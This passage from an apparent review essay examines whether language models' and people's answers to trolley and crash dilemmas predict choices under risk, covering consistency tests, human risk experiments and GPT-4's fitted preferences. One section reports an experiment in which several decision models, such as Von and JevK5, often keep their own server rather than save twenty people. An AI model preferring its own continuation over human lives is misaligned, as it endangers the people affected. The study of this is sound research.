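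This test is severe because a single different answer out of 16 counts as a failure. On average, changing the form altered 16 percent of the large model's answers when the options were still called cases, and 25 percent when they were labeled with letters. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since the researchers used a setting that adds randomness to the answers. The models could follow the instructions, since they did well when one option killed people and the other killed nobody.

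Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold. Their conclusion is convincing for small models, and for attributes such as fitness where even the large models had no clear preference. It is too strong for group size and species, because the large Llama model was most consistent on these two attributes, which are also the ones on which GPT-4 and most people agree. If any crash dilemma answers can support a forecast about risk, those about group size are the best candidates.

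### Twenty people or the model's own server

In autumn 2026, several companies released decision models, which give a choice instead of writing text. The user supplies a situation and a list of options, and the model returns one option or a probability for each (Zinner, 2026, *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*). A program can act on the result directly, so a decision model's answer is closer to conduct than a chatbot's opinion is.

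One of the first of these models was Jev, from the company TypeSafe. *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem* (Landes, 2026) reports an experiment on Jev and 13 other models, covering 5,240 setups. Landes ran it as an individual and published it on a personal website. In the classic trolley problem, Jev diverted the trolley to kill one person instead of five, and 11 of the other 13 models did the same in most of Landes's 24 wordings.

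Landes then replaced the person on the side track with the server that the model runs on. The model could pull the lever, which would destroy its server, or let the trolley kill five people. Jev's answer depended on how Landes described the situation.

| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer | Shorter |
| Place of the server's loss | After the other consequences | Before the other consequences |
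| Jev's scores for pulling the lever in three runs | 0.69, 0.67, 0.72 | 0.40, 0.41, 0.36 |
| Jev's choice | Destroys its server | Lets the five people die |

Landes changed the length and the order together, so we can't tell which change reversed the answer. But asking the same question again is a weak test of stability. Repeating a prompt moved Jev's score by at most 0.05, whereas rewriting it moved the average by 0.30. A tester who used only one wording would have found Jev's answer consistent and wrongly expected the same answer to the other wording.

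These scores are choice probabilities, and their reversal between the two wordings also undermines any forecast about risk, because the same model would need a different forecast for each wording of the same situation. Suppose the trolley would kill the five only with some probability, and Jev weighed outcomes by their probabilities. Under the second wording, Jev keeps its server even when the deaths are certain, so it should also keep it at any lower probability. It gives up the server under the first wording when the deaths are certain, but might keep it if their probability fell below some threshold.

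Landes also raised the number of people to twenty and asked all 14 models the question in 48 versions (24 wordings, each in two orders). Each model answered every version several times, and Landes counted a model as keeping its server if its average score for pulling the lever was 0.5 or lower.

| Versions in which the model kept its server, out of 48 | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-6 Luna, Verdict |
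| 4 | Clef, Winnow-12B |
| 10 | Laya |
| 16 | Jev |
| 17 | SemIf |
| 22 | Mapika 2B, Strands 2B |
| 29 | Nimble 9B |
| 35 | Clef-flash |
| 42 | JevK5 |
| 43 | Kev-4B |
| 47 | Von |

GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI offers through a service for decisions, never let the twenty people die, while Von let them die in all but one of the 48 versions. Both models are therefore predictable on this question, and the wording matters most for models in the middle of the table. Landes warns that the versions are not independent trials and that small differences between models may mean nothing. The cut-off also loses information, because a model that scored 0.49 every time would count as keeping its server in all 48 versions, just like a model that scored 0.01.

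Jev's other answers are hard to explain by the number of lives at stake. When stopping the trolley meant pushing its server off a footbridge, Jev did so in 40 of 48 versions to save five people. When the server was on the side track, Jev sacrificed it in only 32 of 48 versions to save twenty. If Jev had compared only the server's value with the number of deaths, it would have sacrificed the server at least as often for twenty people as for five.

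Landes's experiment is small and informal, and it tests a choice between people and a machine rather than a crash dilemma. It is still useful evidence because it covers recent models whose answers other programs can act on, and because it includes both stable and unstable answers.

### Whether the choices form a ranking

Answers that vary with the wording could still be useful if the model had one underlying ranking of outcomes and sometimes misapplied it. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for such a ranking in *Do large language models rank moral values?* The ranking must be transitive, meaning that a model that judges A worse than B, and B worse than C, must also judge A worse than C. If it judges C worse than A instead, its choices form a cycle. No set of numbers can then represent how bad it considers each outcome, so there is no value of d(n) from which to calculate a switching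 probability.

Wasson and colleagues gave the model pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, and it had to name the situation that was morally worse. One pair consists of a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats and a professor who gives a student a bad grade out of dislike. The descriptions covered seven kinds of wrongdoing: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, restriction of liberty, disloyalty, disrespect for authority, and offences against purity or religion. The researchers paired each kind with every other, which made 21 pairs, and prepared six versions of these pairs, from the most severe wrongs to the mildest.

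They presented every pair in both orders. This produced 12 sets of choices for each of five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each option as its first token, rather than collecting answers. They then applied three tests to the 60 sets.

| Test | What a set must satisfy | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
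| Weak | One ranking agrees with every pair at least 50 percent of the time | 36 of 60 |
| Strict | One ranking agrees with every pair at least 90 percent of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture | The probabilities could come from drawing at random from several rankings | 13 of 60 |

The mixture test allows for a model that represents a range of moral views. A model can fail it and still pass the weak test. Suppose a model always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, but is evenly split between A and C. It passes the weak test, because 50 percent is enough. It fails the mixture test, because every ranking in the mixture would have to put A as worse than C.

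GPT-5.2 did best. It passed the weak test in 10 of its 12 sets and produced six of the eight sets that passed the strict test. DeepSeek passed the weak test nine times but never passed the strict test, so its rankings were usually consistent but not strong.

The models gave a consistent ranking only 60 percent of the time, but a model that guessed would almost never do so. There are about 2.1 million ways to answer 21 questions with two options each, and only 5,040 of them, or 0.24 percent, form a consistent ranking. The models' choices therefore had some structure, but much of it depended on the layout. Reversing the order in which the two situations appeared changed the ranking, or where it was inconsistent, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst kind of wrong to the second least bad. If the seven wrongs always appear in the same sequence, a model can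 produce a consistent ranking just by picking whichever situation comes first, and reversing the sequence would reverse that ranking.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, as many studies of models' morals do. With these averages, four of the five models passed both the weak and the mixture tests. All four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad, much as most people do. But the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. Gemini's averages passed the mixture test although none of its 12 sets had.

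Averaging can also turn consistent rankings into a circle. In one example from Wasson and colleagues, a model judges A worse than B with a probability of 0.9, B worse than C with 0.6, and A worse than C with 0.9, which fits the ranking A, B, C, from worst to best. In another set of choices, the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which fits the ranking B, C, A. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so A seems worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

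An average marginal component effect is an average of the same kind, taken over thousands of prompts. A model might spare the larger group every time when the prompt mentions that group first, but only half the time when the prompt mentions it second. If both orders are equally common, the model spares the larger group in 75 percent of its answers and has an effect of 0.50. That is nearly identical to the human result, but the model has no fixed tendency to spare the larger group three times out of four. In a product, a single program would probably describe every situation in the same format. The model would then spare the larger group either always or half the time, and the published average would be wrong in both cases.

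An average over both orders is more reliable when it is extreme. If a model spares the larger group in 95 percent of answers over two equally common orders, it must do so at least 90 percent of the time in each, because even 100 percent in one order could not offset a rate below 90 percent in the other. Balanced tests can therefore establish a strong preference for larger groups, but a moderate, human-looking score for age or status might average very different rates in the two orders. Averaging is still worthwhile because it cancels out a fixed preference for one label, but a study should also report the results for each order.

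It is uncertain how far the findings of Wasson and colleagues apply to crash dilemmas. The models in their study compared different kinds of wrongs, such as cruelty to animals and disloyalty, which are hard to place on one scale. Five deaths and one death are already on the same scale, so a model may rank them more consistently. The wrongs in each set also differed somewhat in severity, so some changes in ranking between sets could be reasonable responses to different stories. Different stories cannot explain the effect of presentation order, however, because the stories in that comparison were identical.

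### Answers after reasoning

The five models in that study had to answer immediately, because the researchers couldn't read the token probabilities once a model had started to reason. Many current models can reason in writing before they answer, which might make their choices more stable. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) compared instant and reasoned answers from five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model answered 100 moral questions three times in each mode. Fifteen of the questions were versions of the trolley problem, including one about an autonomous vehicle.

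Reasoning rarely changed the verdict. The majority answer differed between the two modes in 1 percent of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek and 9 percent for Qwen. The models more often changed the ethical theory they cited for their verdict, in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios. Because the stated theory is less stable than the verdict, it is a poor basis for predicting how a model would treat a new case.

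Madur also found good evidence of stability. Ten of the scenarios had two wordings with the same meaning, and every model gave the same verdict to both wordings in at least nine of the ten, with or without reasoning. Oh and Demberg found much less stability. Madur's models are much newer, which may explain some of the difference. Madur also only rephrased the scenarios, whereas Oh and Demberg swapped the labels and the order of the options as well, which caused many of the changes in their results. Ten pairs are too few to estimate a rate precisely, so a model that was consistent on all ten could still change its answer fairly often in a larger test.

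The five models gave the same instant verdict in 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, they seemed to agree more when they reasoned first. On average, 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed when answering instantly and 6.7 when reasoning first. This finding is weak because it is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests in the paper. Madur also selected the 21 scenarios because the instant answers disagreed, so some increase was likely even if reasoning had no effect. Agreement over all 100 scenarios barely changed.

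The amount of reasoning also varied widely. Claude used an average of 33 tokens per answer and Qwen used 2,639. Claude's low rate of change may partly reflect how little it reasoned. Gemini's "instant" setting still allows a minimal amount of reasoning. The experiment suggests that instant answers are a fair guide to the verdicts models reach after light reasoning. Madur did not test whether reasoning would remove the sensitivity to order that Wasson and colleagues found.

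### How confident the models are

If models were less confident in their unstable answers, a tester could use confidence to tell which answers to trust. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of 32 open models in Moral Machine cases, with 1,000 dilemmas for each of the nine attributes. They made each model begin its answer with "Case" and recorded the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. Their measure of confidence is (2p - 1)², where p is the probability of the preferred option. It is 0 when the model is evenly split, 0.64 when p is 0.9, and 1 when the model is certain.

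Confidence depended far more on the model than on the dilemma. Most Gemma models were confident about everything and most Llama models about very little. People largely agree that a car should spare the larger group but are almost evenly divided on whether it should stay on course or swerve, whereas most of the models were about equally confident in both kinds of case. High confidence therefore does not show that a particular dilemma was easy for the model. Kwon and colleagues did not test whether confident answers hold up better when a dilemma is reworded, but if a model is equally confident about everything, its confidence can't help a tester tell its stable answers from its unstable ones.

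The researchers then applied dropout, which randomly switches off some of a model's internal connections while it works out an answer. When they switched off 10 percent of the attention weights, which control how much the words in a text influence one another, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human results and seven moved further away. The distance for the Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters fell from 0.70 to 0.55.

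Kwon and colleagues suggest that making models less certain can bring their moral decisions closer to people's. Dropout may instead have helped by weakening the models' preference for one label, which Oh and Demberg had found. It hardly changed the models' average uncertainty about single answers, but it made the answers depend more on the dilemma. A model that gives "Case 1" a probability of 0.9 in every dilemma is as confident as one that gives it 0.9 in half of the dilemmas and 0.1 in the rest, but only the second model's answers depend on who would die. The distance from human results is also lower for models whose answers are as mixed as a crowd's, so a lower distance after dropout does not prove better moral judgement.

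A model's confidence in its answers also doesn't show how cautious it would be about risk. Gemma had high confidence and Llama had low confidence, but every death in the cases they answered was certain, so we can't tell which model would accept a 15 percent chance of killing five people to save one.

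## People asked to distribute risk instead of choosing a victim

Researchers have asked people what chance of killing five people they would accept to save one. In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) changed the trolley problem by giving the five people a chance of getting out of the way. They ran three online studies with 1,011 US residents.

### The trolley problem with a chance of survival

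In the first two studies the chance that the five would escape was 1, 20, 50 or 80 percent, while the one person on the other track would still certainly die. In the third, an empty self-driving car reached a point where the road narrowed and had to endanger either five road workers or one. Here the chance of an accident was never above 1 percent. Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, a doctoral thesis that summarises the work, gives these shares:

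| Chance of hitting the five | Chance of hitting the one | Expected deaths, five against one | People who chose to endanger the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5 against 1 | 92% |
| 99% | 100% | 4.95 against 1 | 91% |
| 20% | 100% | 1 against 1 | 49% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.05 against 0.01 | 90% |

The last row is good evidence that dilemma answers carry over to risk. Dividing both risks by 100 barely changed people's answers, as expected utility theory implies, even though the scenario also changed from a runaway trolley to a car at roadworks. When Krügel and Uhl lowered the risk to the five workers to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 percent, support for endangering the single worker fell gradually, as it had in the trolley version.

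In the third row expected deaths are equal, which puts the counting system exactly at its switching probability, and people split almost evenly. That split is consistent with the public counting deaths, but it would also appear if half the participants were disaster-averse and the other half needed a much higher risk to the five before they would sacrifice anyone. Since 92 percent chose the one when every death was certain and 49 percent did so at 20 percent, roughly 43 percent of people have a switching probability between 0.2 and 1. The ordinary dilemma cannot distinguish them from the people who would still divert the trolley at 20 percent.

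Krügel concludes that risk changes moral judgements gradually, not abruptly as critics such as Nyholm and Smids had suspected. This is true of the group average, but each individual could still switch abruptly at some threshold, and the average would decline smoothly as long as the thresholds differed. Each participant answered only one question, so the studies have no data on how the same person answers under certainty and under risk.

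### A preference for staying in the lane

In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues put one person at risk on each side, so that the car's two options differed only in the odds of a collision and the manoeuvre. They recruited 872 people for the first of their two studies through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants read about a self-driving car travelling down a road when a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of it. The car brakes hard either way, but it can stay in its lane and risk hitting the pedestrian, or swerve right and risk hitting a bystander on the pavement.

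The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20, 50 or 80 percent. Some participants learned that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50 percent. Others learned that the car's systems could not estimate it, which is uncertainty in the strict sense.

*To crash or swerve?* (2018), a summary from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that more than 85 percent of participants wanted the car to stay in its lane, which endangered a pedestrian, rather than swerve, which endangered a bystander. The bystander's risk was 50 percent, so someone who only compared the known chances would stay when the pedestrian's risk was 20 percent, have no preference at 50 and swerve at 80. Nobody chose to swerve at 20 percent, and people still found staying more acceptable at 50. If the 85 percent is an average over three equal-sized groups, at least 55 percent of the group given the 80 percent risk must have wanted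 the car to stay, because the share in each of the other groups can't exceed 100 percent.

Meder and colleagues think people treat staying as a reasonable default. It follows the normal rules of driving, keeps the car easier to control and requires no information about the alternatives. This is close to Davnall's recommendation. A participant who stayed whatever the odds would resemble the braking system, because no probability would make either one switch.

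When the bystander's risk was unknown, the share of participants who wanted the car to stay fell to about 70 percent, lower than when the risk was 50 percent. If participants had assumed the worst about the unknown risk, the share should have risen. Some therefore seem to have treated the unknown risk as lower than 50 percent.

The Moral Machine would have been a poor guide to these results. Its answers were split almost evenly between staying on course and swerving, which would have led us to expect little preference for either. Much of the difference is probably due to the brakes, which never work in the Moral Machine, whereas the car in the experiment by Meder and colleagues makes an emergency stop. The chances of a collision in their study also went no higher than 80 percent, so the effect of braking is hard to separate from the effect of risk.

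Krügel and Uhl's participants showed no comparable preference for inaction. When expected deaths were equal, about half diverted the trolley, killing the one person. One explanation is that the preference is specific to driving, where learners are taught to brake in lane. Another is that five people on one side gave participants a reason to intervene that a single pedestrian did not.

In their second study, Meder and colleagues asked 766 people how the car should behave and how acceptable each manoeuvre was. Some participants also learned what had happened. When the car had stayed in its lane, their judgements were the same whether or not it then hit someone. When it had swerved, about 40 percent preferred swerving if there had been no collision, but fewer than 20 percent did if there had been one. In *Moral Hindsight*, Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer also report a hindsight effect in moral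 dilemmas.

In a crash dilemma, respondents know before choosing that swerving will kill someone. Their answers may therefore be more like judgments made after a fatal accident than advice given before one, and may understate how many people would accept swerving as a policy when it usually harms nobody.

### Choosing a position between two cars

Cars also distribute risk when no emergency is in sight, as defenders of the Moral Machine pointed out with their statistical version of the trolley problem. Krügel and Uhl turned this idea into an experiment, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024 under the same title as the thesis, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. On a screen, a yellow self-driving car travels between two other vehicles, and the participant moves it left or right in 99 small increments. The closer the car is to a vehicle, the more likely it is to hit that vehicle. This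 risk grows exponentially, so the exact middle gives the lowest chance of any crash. Participants were told that a crash was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved.

Suppose the self-driving car is empty, the car on its left carries five people and the car on its right carries one. If it drives in the middle of the road, its chance of hitting each car is 10 in a million per trip. Each step to the right halves the chance of hitting the five and doubles the chance of hitting the one. The table gives the results for a million trips. The last column uses the disaster-averse rule, which counts a crash that kills five as 25 and a crash that kills one as 1.

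| Position | Crashes with the five | Crashes with the one | All crashes | Expected deaths | Disaster-averse total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 260 |
| One step right | 5 | 20 | 25 | 45 | 145 |
| Two steps right | 2.5 | 40 | 42.5 | 52.5 | 102.5 |
| Three steps right | 1.25 | 80 | 81.25 | 86.25 | 111.25 |

A system that only tries to avoid crashes stays in the middle. The counting system moves one step to the right, where there are five more crashes but 15 fewer deaths. The disaster-averse system moves two steps to the right, even though it gives the same answer as the counting system when it must kill either five people or one.

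The task can thus distinguish between systems that a crash dilemma cannot. With a fine enough scale, each system would put the car where a tiny move in either direction adds as much badness on one side as it removes on the other. When the chances halve and double as they do here, the chance of hitting the one divided by the chance of hitting the five equals d(5)/d(1) at that point. The ratio is 5 for the counting system and 25 for the disaster-averse system. The switching probability is the inverse of this ratio, so a tester who knew the chances could calculate it from where someone put the car.

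Krügel and Uhl gave the task to 1,807 people in Germany, a sample representative by age, gender and region. Each participant saw one of 29 traffic situations, with one to five people in the neighbouring cars. When there was one person on each side, participants put the car almost exactly in the middle on average. When the numbers were unequal, they put it closer to the vehicle with fewer people, and they gave the fuller one more room as the imbalance grew. Mirror-image versions of the situations gave the same pattern, so it was not due to a preference for one side of the road.

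The preference for sparing larger groups, among the strongest in crash dilemmas, therefore reappears in ordinary traffic. Answers to the dilemma correctly predict which way people will move the car, but not how far. The published averages don't show how far individuals moved it either, since they may combine people who stayed in the middle with people who moved a long way.

Most participants in the main study probably understood where the car was safest, and so knew they were accepting more crashes in exchange for less deadly ones. In a follow-up, Krügel and Uhl invited some of them back and put them in the self-driving car, between a car with five people and a car with one. They asked 51 of them to find the position with the lowest chance of a collision, and the average answer was almost exactly the middle. In a final question to everyone in the follow-up, 99 of 108 people correctly identified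 the middle.

Some participants in the main study also had to imagine being the passenger in the self-driving car. In the example above, moving one step to the right would raise the passenger's chance of dying from 20 to 25 in a million, but expected deaths per million trips, including the passenger's, would fall from 80 to 70. A passenger who valued their own life ten times as much as a stranger's would move the car only about a fifth of a step. In the experiment, participants moved the car about as far when they imagined being in it as when it was empty.

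By contrast, in a well-known 2016 study of crash dilemmas, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but would rather buy a car that protected its passengers at all costs. They called this the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles. Krügel and Uhl infer that people are more altruistic when the outcome is a risk than when it is certain.

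The inference is plausible, since an added risk of a few in a million is a much smaller sacrifice than certain death. But the selfishness in the 2016 study was clearest when people considered what to buy, whereas participants in the lane-position task chose where the car should drive. Krügel and Uhl also acknowledge that participants may not have identified with the passenger, and suggest repeating the experiment with real money that participants lose if their car crashes.

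### Agreement across eight countries

In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries how they would distribute traffic risks. In every country, the vast majority weighed the probability of an accident against its severity instead of simply minimising the probability. The weight given to each hardly differed between countries. The social dilemma disappeared in all eight. In the German study, respondents had given cyclists slightly more room than a car with one passenger, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the larger study, respondents in all eight countries gave cyclists no more advantage than their greater vulnerability would justify.

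Krügel and Uhl conclude that a global consensus should be easier to reach on the ethics of risk than on the ethics of crashing. In the Moral Machine experiment, countries fell into three clusters with different preferences. Predictions based on those clusters of how each country would want cars to distribute everyday risk would have overestimated the disagreement that Krügel and Uhl found.

This doesn't show that risk makes cultures agree. The clusters differed most visibly on whether to favour the young, women and people of high status, and a choice between a likelier crash and a deadlier one involves none of these. People in different countries may agree more about numbers of deaths than about whose death matters most, whether or not the deaths are certain. The American trolley studies offer some support for this, since replacing certain deaths with equally small risks barely changed people's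 answers.

The two projects also measured differences between countries in different ways. The Moral Machine's clusters rest on standardised scores, which can make small gaps between countries look large. The Moral Machine also relied on volunteers and compared 130 countries, so outliers were more likely to appear than in the other project's eight. A fairer test would ask people in each country to choose between a larger and a smaller group twice, once with certain deaths and once with unequal risks. Researchers could then see whether countries' answers are more alike when the choice involves risks.

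### Shocking one mouse to spare five

The participants in these studies only gave answers. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets of Ghent University, compared students' answers with what they did when faced with a dilemma in a laboratory. The students first rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person to save several in ten hypothetical dilemmas. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to the laboratory, one at a time.

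Each student saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenter explained that the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed a button to send the current to the single mouse. In fact the machine gave no shocks. Another 83 students completed the ten dilemmas, then read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

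Of the students who faced real mice, 84 percent pressed the button, compared with 66 percent of those who only imagined the scene. The hypothetical answers correctly predicted what most students would do, but they made students seem about twice as likely to refrain from pressing it as they were.

Hypothetical answers were less useful for predicting what individuals did. Students who were more willing to sacrifice one person in the ten dilemmas were also more willing to shock one imaginary mouse, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no relation. With real mice, the odds ratio was only 1.35 and not statistically significant. Measures of empathy, psychopathy and moral identity did not predict the real decision either. However, students who were more willing to sacrifice one for several in the dilemmas reported less doubt and discomfort and, if they pressed the button, pressed it sooner.

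Afterwards the students were on average 55 percent sure that there would be no shock, but most had felt very uncomfortable. Only 12 had been completely certain that there would be no shock, and excluding them did not change the results. The students were therefore deciding under uncertainty, although nobody had designed the experiment that way. But their doubts applied equally to both cages, so they should not have affected the choice of anyone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities. This differs from a situation in which five mice have a good chance of escaping and one has none.

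In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, one of several critical commentaries on the experiment, Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out that it was not the first comparison of its kind, because they had already run trolley problems with real consequences. In one of these, participants' decisions affected the distribution of meals donated to children. They also objected to the deception, which might have made the students suspicious. Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* that the children gained meals whatever participants decided, so nobody had to inflict harm. They added that suspicion had no measurable effect on the mouse results.

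Evans and Brandt raised the more damaging statistical objection that a significant relation in one group and a non-significant relation in another do not show that the two relations differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets accept this, and add that with 83 people in the hypothetical group, the study had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. They maintain that the test with real mice was sensitive enough on its own, because it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.74.

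Plunkett and Greene reanalysed the data with a single score for how much each student preferred sacrificing one over letting several come to harm. The relation between this score and the real decision came close to statistical significance. Bostyn and Roets object that the score combines two measures that should stay separate. Even if Plunkett and Greene are right, the relation is weak. Only about 31 of the 192 students did not press the button, so predicting that every student would press it would have been right 84 percent of the time without using the dilemma answers.

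Bostyn and Roets called for large replications by other laboratories. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, the later experiment on human volunteers, was not an exact replication, but it was much larger and found a moderate relation between people's answers and their actions. The most reasonable reading of the two experiments is that answers help predict how people will act, but not well enough to rely on for any one person.

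### From people to machines

The experiments on people give good reasons to test machines differently. Tests could vary the larger group's chance of death, put equal numbers on both sides, or ask for a position between two cars. Each of these would reveal something about any decision-maker that a crash dilemma leaves out. The experiments also give designers an idea of what the public would accept. Krügel defends such surveys, arguing that the people who bear the risks of road traffic should have a say in how cars distribute them.

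People's answers do not justify a forecast of what a machine will do. If 49 percent of Americans would divert a trolley when the five face a 20 percent risk, a language model might do so every time or never. A model trained on human writing could have learned the usual answer to the famous version of the problem without learning how people's answers change with the odds. People may prefer to brake in lane because of the habits of trained drivers, which a machine lacks unless its design or training supplies a substitute. Only experiments on models can show whether they respond to risk as people do.

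A driving system may match human preferences only because of a setting an engineer chose. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a motion planner, the software that chooses a car's path, which can minimise the risk to its own car, to other road users or to everyone together. The choice matters because a manoeuvre such as cutting in front of a slower vehicle may be low-risk for the car that makes it and still feel dangerous to the people in the other one. When the planner minimised everyone's risk together, it reduced overall risk the most, but its own car took on slightly more. Krügel and Uhl's participants made a similar trade when they imagined themselves as passengers. If an engineer set the same planner to protect its own car, it would drive differently, even though nobody's moral preferences had changed.

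## Language models given fatality risks and ordinary traffic

Krügel and Uhl's participants changed their answers as the odds changed. Language models could do the same in *Where is morality on wheels?* (Xu, Sengar and colleagues, 2025), which attached a probability of death to each side of a crash dilemma. In the dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and it can either swerve into a concrete barrier, which endangers its passengers, or continue and hit the pedestrians on the crossing. The model is told how many people are in each group and how likely they are to die, then chooses.

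### Crash dilemmas with percentages

Each group has two, four or six people. None, half or all of them are young (aged 5 to 29), and none, half or all are female. The fatality risk is 20, 40 or 60 percent for passengers and 40, 60 or 80 percent for pedestrians, who have less protection. The pedestrians cross either legally or illegally. Eight attributes with three values and one with two make 3⁸ × 2 = 13,122 scenarios. Xu and colleagues gave all of them to five models: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini from OpenAI, and Mistral-Large from the French company Mistral AI. The versions date from 2023 and 2024, so they are several generations old.

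From the expected deaths on each side, we can work out what a counting system, which treats every death as equally bad, would do.

| Expected deaths | Scenarios | Counting system |
|---|---|---|
| Higher among pedestrians | 8,262 | saves the pedestrians |
| Equal | 1,782 | has no preference |
| Higher among passengers | 3,078 | saves the passengers |

Mistral-Large and GPT-4o Mini saved the pedestrians in all 13,122 scenarios, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o nearly always did. This choice adds the most expected deaths when six passengers each face a 60 percent risk of death and two pedestrians each face a 40 percent risk. Hitting the barrier means 3.6 expected deaths, while hitting the pedestrians means 0.8. A model that weighs outcomes by their probabilities would save the pedestrians in this case only if it counted a pedestrian's death as more than 4.5 times as bad as a passenger's.

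Someone could hold that view because, for example, the pedestrians never agreed to ride in the car. But the highest ratio in the design is 4.5, so the answers don't show whether pedestrians are weighted very heavily or the numbers are ignored. Saving the pedestrians was also always labeled "Case 1", so the answers could also reflect a habit of choosing one label, which Oh and Demberg found in some models.

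The two models whose choices never varied picked the option with more expected deaths in 3,078 scenarios, and in 1,458 they saved pedestrians at 40 percent risk rather than passengers at 60 percent. These results fit neither part of Xu and colleagues' suggestion that the models tend to minimise overall harm and protect whichever group is at greater risk. Mistral-Large's explanations emphasised minimising harm, but its choices did not vary with the amount of harm.

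If the percentages really do not affect these two models' answers, one crash dilemma between passengers and pedestrians would be enough to predict all 13,122 answers. The dilemma would have perfect predictive validity because the models do not respond to risk at all.

### Deaths that are both certain and probable

The wording of the scenarios makes that conclusion less secure. In Case 1, as Xu and colleagues describe it, the car hits the barrier, its passengers die and the pedestrians are unharmed. In Case 2, the pedestrians die and the passengers survive. Yet the scenarios also give each group a fatality risk well below 100 percent. Read literally, they are ordinary crash dilemmas, which gives a model good reason to disregard the percentages.

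On that reading, the choice is between the certain deaths of six passengers and those of two pedestrians. Always saving the pedestrians can mean more deaths on either reading, so the two models still never based their choice on the numbers. But we cannot conclude that they misjudged a risk, because the text may have described the deaths as certain.

The way Xu and colleagues developed the prompt may also have affected the results. They tested drafts on 100 random scenarios over five rounds and revised the wording until the answers were stable. This is a sensible precaution against random answers, but it could favour a wording that makes models give the same answer whatever the numbers are.

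A better prompt would give each passenger a 60 percent chance of dying if the car hits the barrier and would leave out who dies. Researchers would also need scenarios with a 100 percent risk on both sides to compare a model's answers about certain deaths with its answers about probable ones under the same wording.

### What changed GPT-4's answers

GPT-4 was the only one of the five language models whose choices varied enough for Xu and colleagues to fit a logit model, a formula that turns the features of a scenario into the probability of a choice. The formula multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant to get a score, U. The probability of saving the passengers is e^U / (1 + e^U), so a score of -2 means about 12 percent, 0 means 50 percent and 2 means about 88 percent.

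The method finds the coefficients that best reproduce a language model's recorded answers, so it works only if those answers vary. When a model always saves the pedestrians, the fit keeps improving as the constant falls towards minus infinity, and there is no variation for the other features to explain. This is why the method failed for Mistral-Large and GPT-4o Mini. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o saved the passengers so rarely that their estimates were not statistically significant.

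For GPT-4 the constant was -10.117, showing a strong tendency to save the pedestrians. The coefficients were 10.178 for passenger risk and -4.984 for pedestrian risk, with risk written as a fraction. Raising the passengers' risk from 0.2 to 0.6 therefore adds about 4.1 to the score, which multiplies the odds of saving the passengers by nearly 60. Raising the pedestrians' risk from 0.4 to 0.8 subtracts about 2.0, which divides the odds of saving the passengers by about seven. The formula also has smaller terms for each group's expected deaths, which change these figures slightly.

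The paper is inconsistent about the meaning of one large coefficient, 2.662 for the pedestrians' behaviour. A passage on decision trees treats the higher value of this variable as law-abiding, which would mean that GPT-4 was more willing to hit people who obeyed the law. According to the discussion, however, the models blamed jaywalkers. The table follows this second reading, which is more plausible, and applies the published coefficients to six passengers and two pedestrians at 40 percent risk, with half of each group young and half female.

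| Passengers' risk | Expected deaths, passengers against pedestrians | GPT-4 saves passengers, pedestrians crossing legally | GPT-4 saves passengers, pedestrians jaywalking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 against 0.8 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 40% | 2.4 against 0.8 | 2% | 20% |
| 60% | 3.6 against 0.8 | 15% | 71% |

The last two columns show choice probabilities. A counting system would save the passengers in every row, because it switches to saving them at a passenger risk of 13 percent. GPT-4 becomes more likely than not to save them at about 52 percent if the pedestrians are jaywalking. If the pedestrians are crossing legally, it does not reach that point at any risk in the tested range. GPT-4 did respond to risk, but the passengers' risk had to be much higher than for a counting system before it favored saving them.

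In the middle row everyone faces the same risk, so a model's choice between certain deaths should also apply here. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's crash dilemmas, GPT-4 spared the larger group at least 95 percent of the time, so we would expect it to save the six passengers. But according to the fitted formula, it would usually put them at risk. It may give pedestrians priority even when they are outnumbered, prefer "Case 1", or be responding to the different prompt. Its strong average preference for larger groups did not predict its choice when the smaller group was always on foot.

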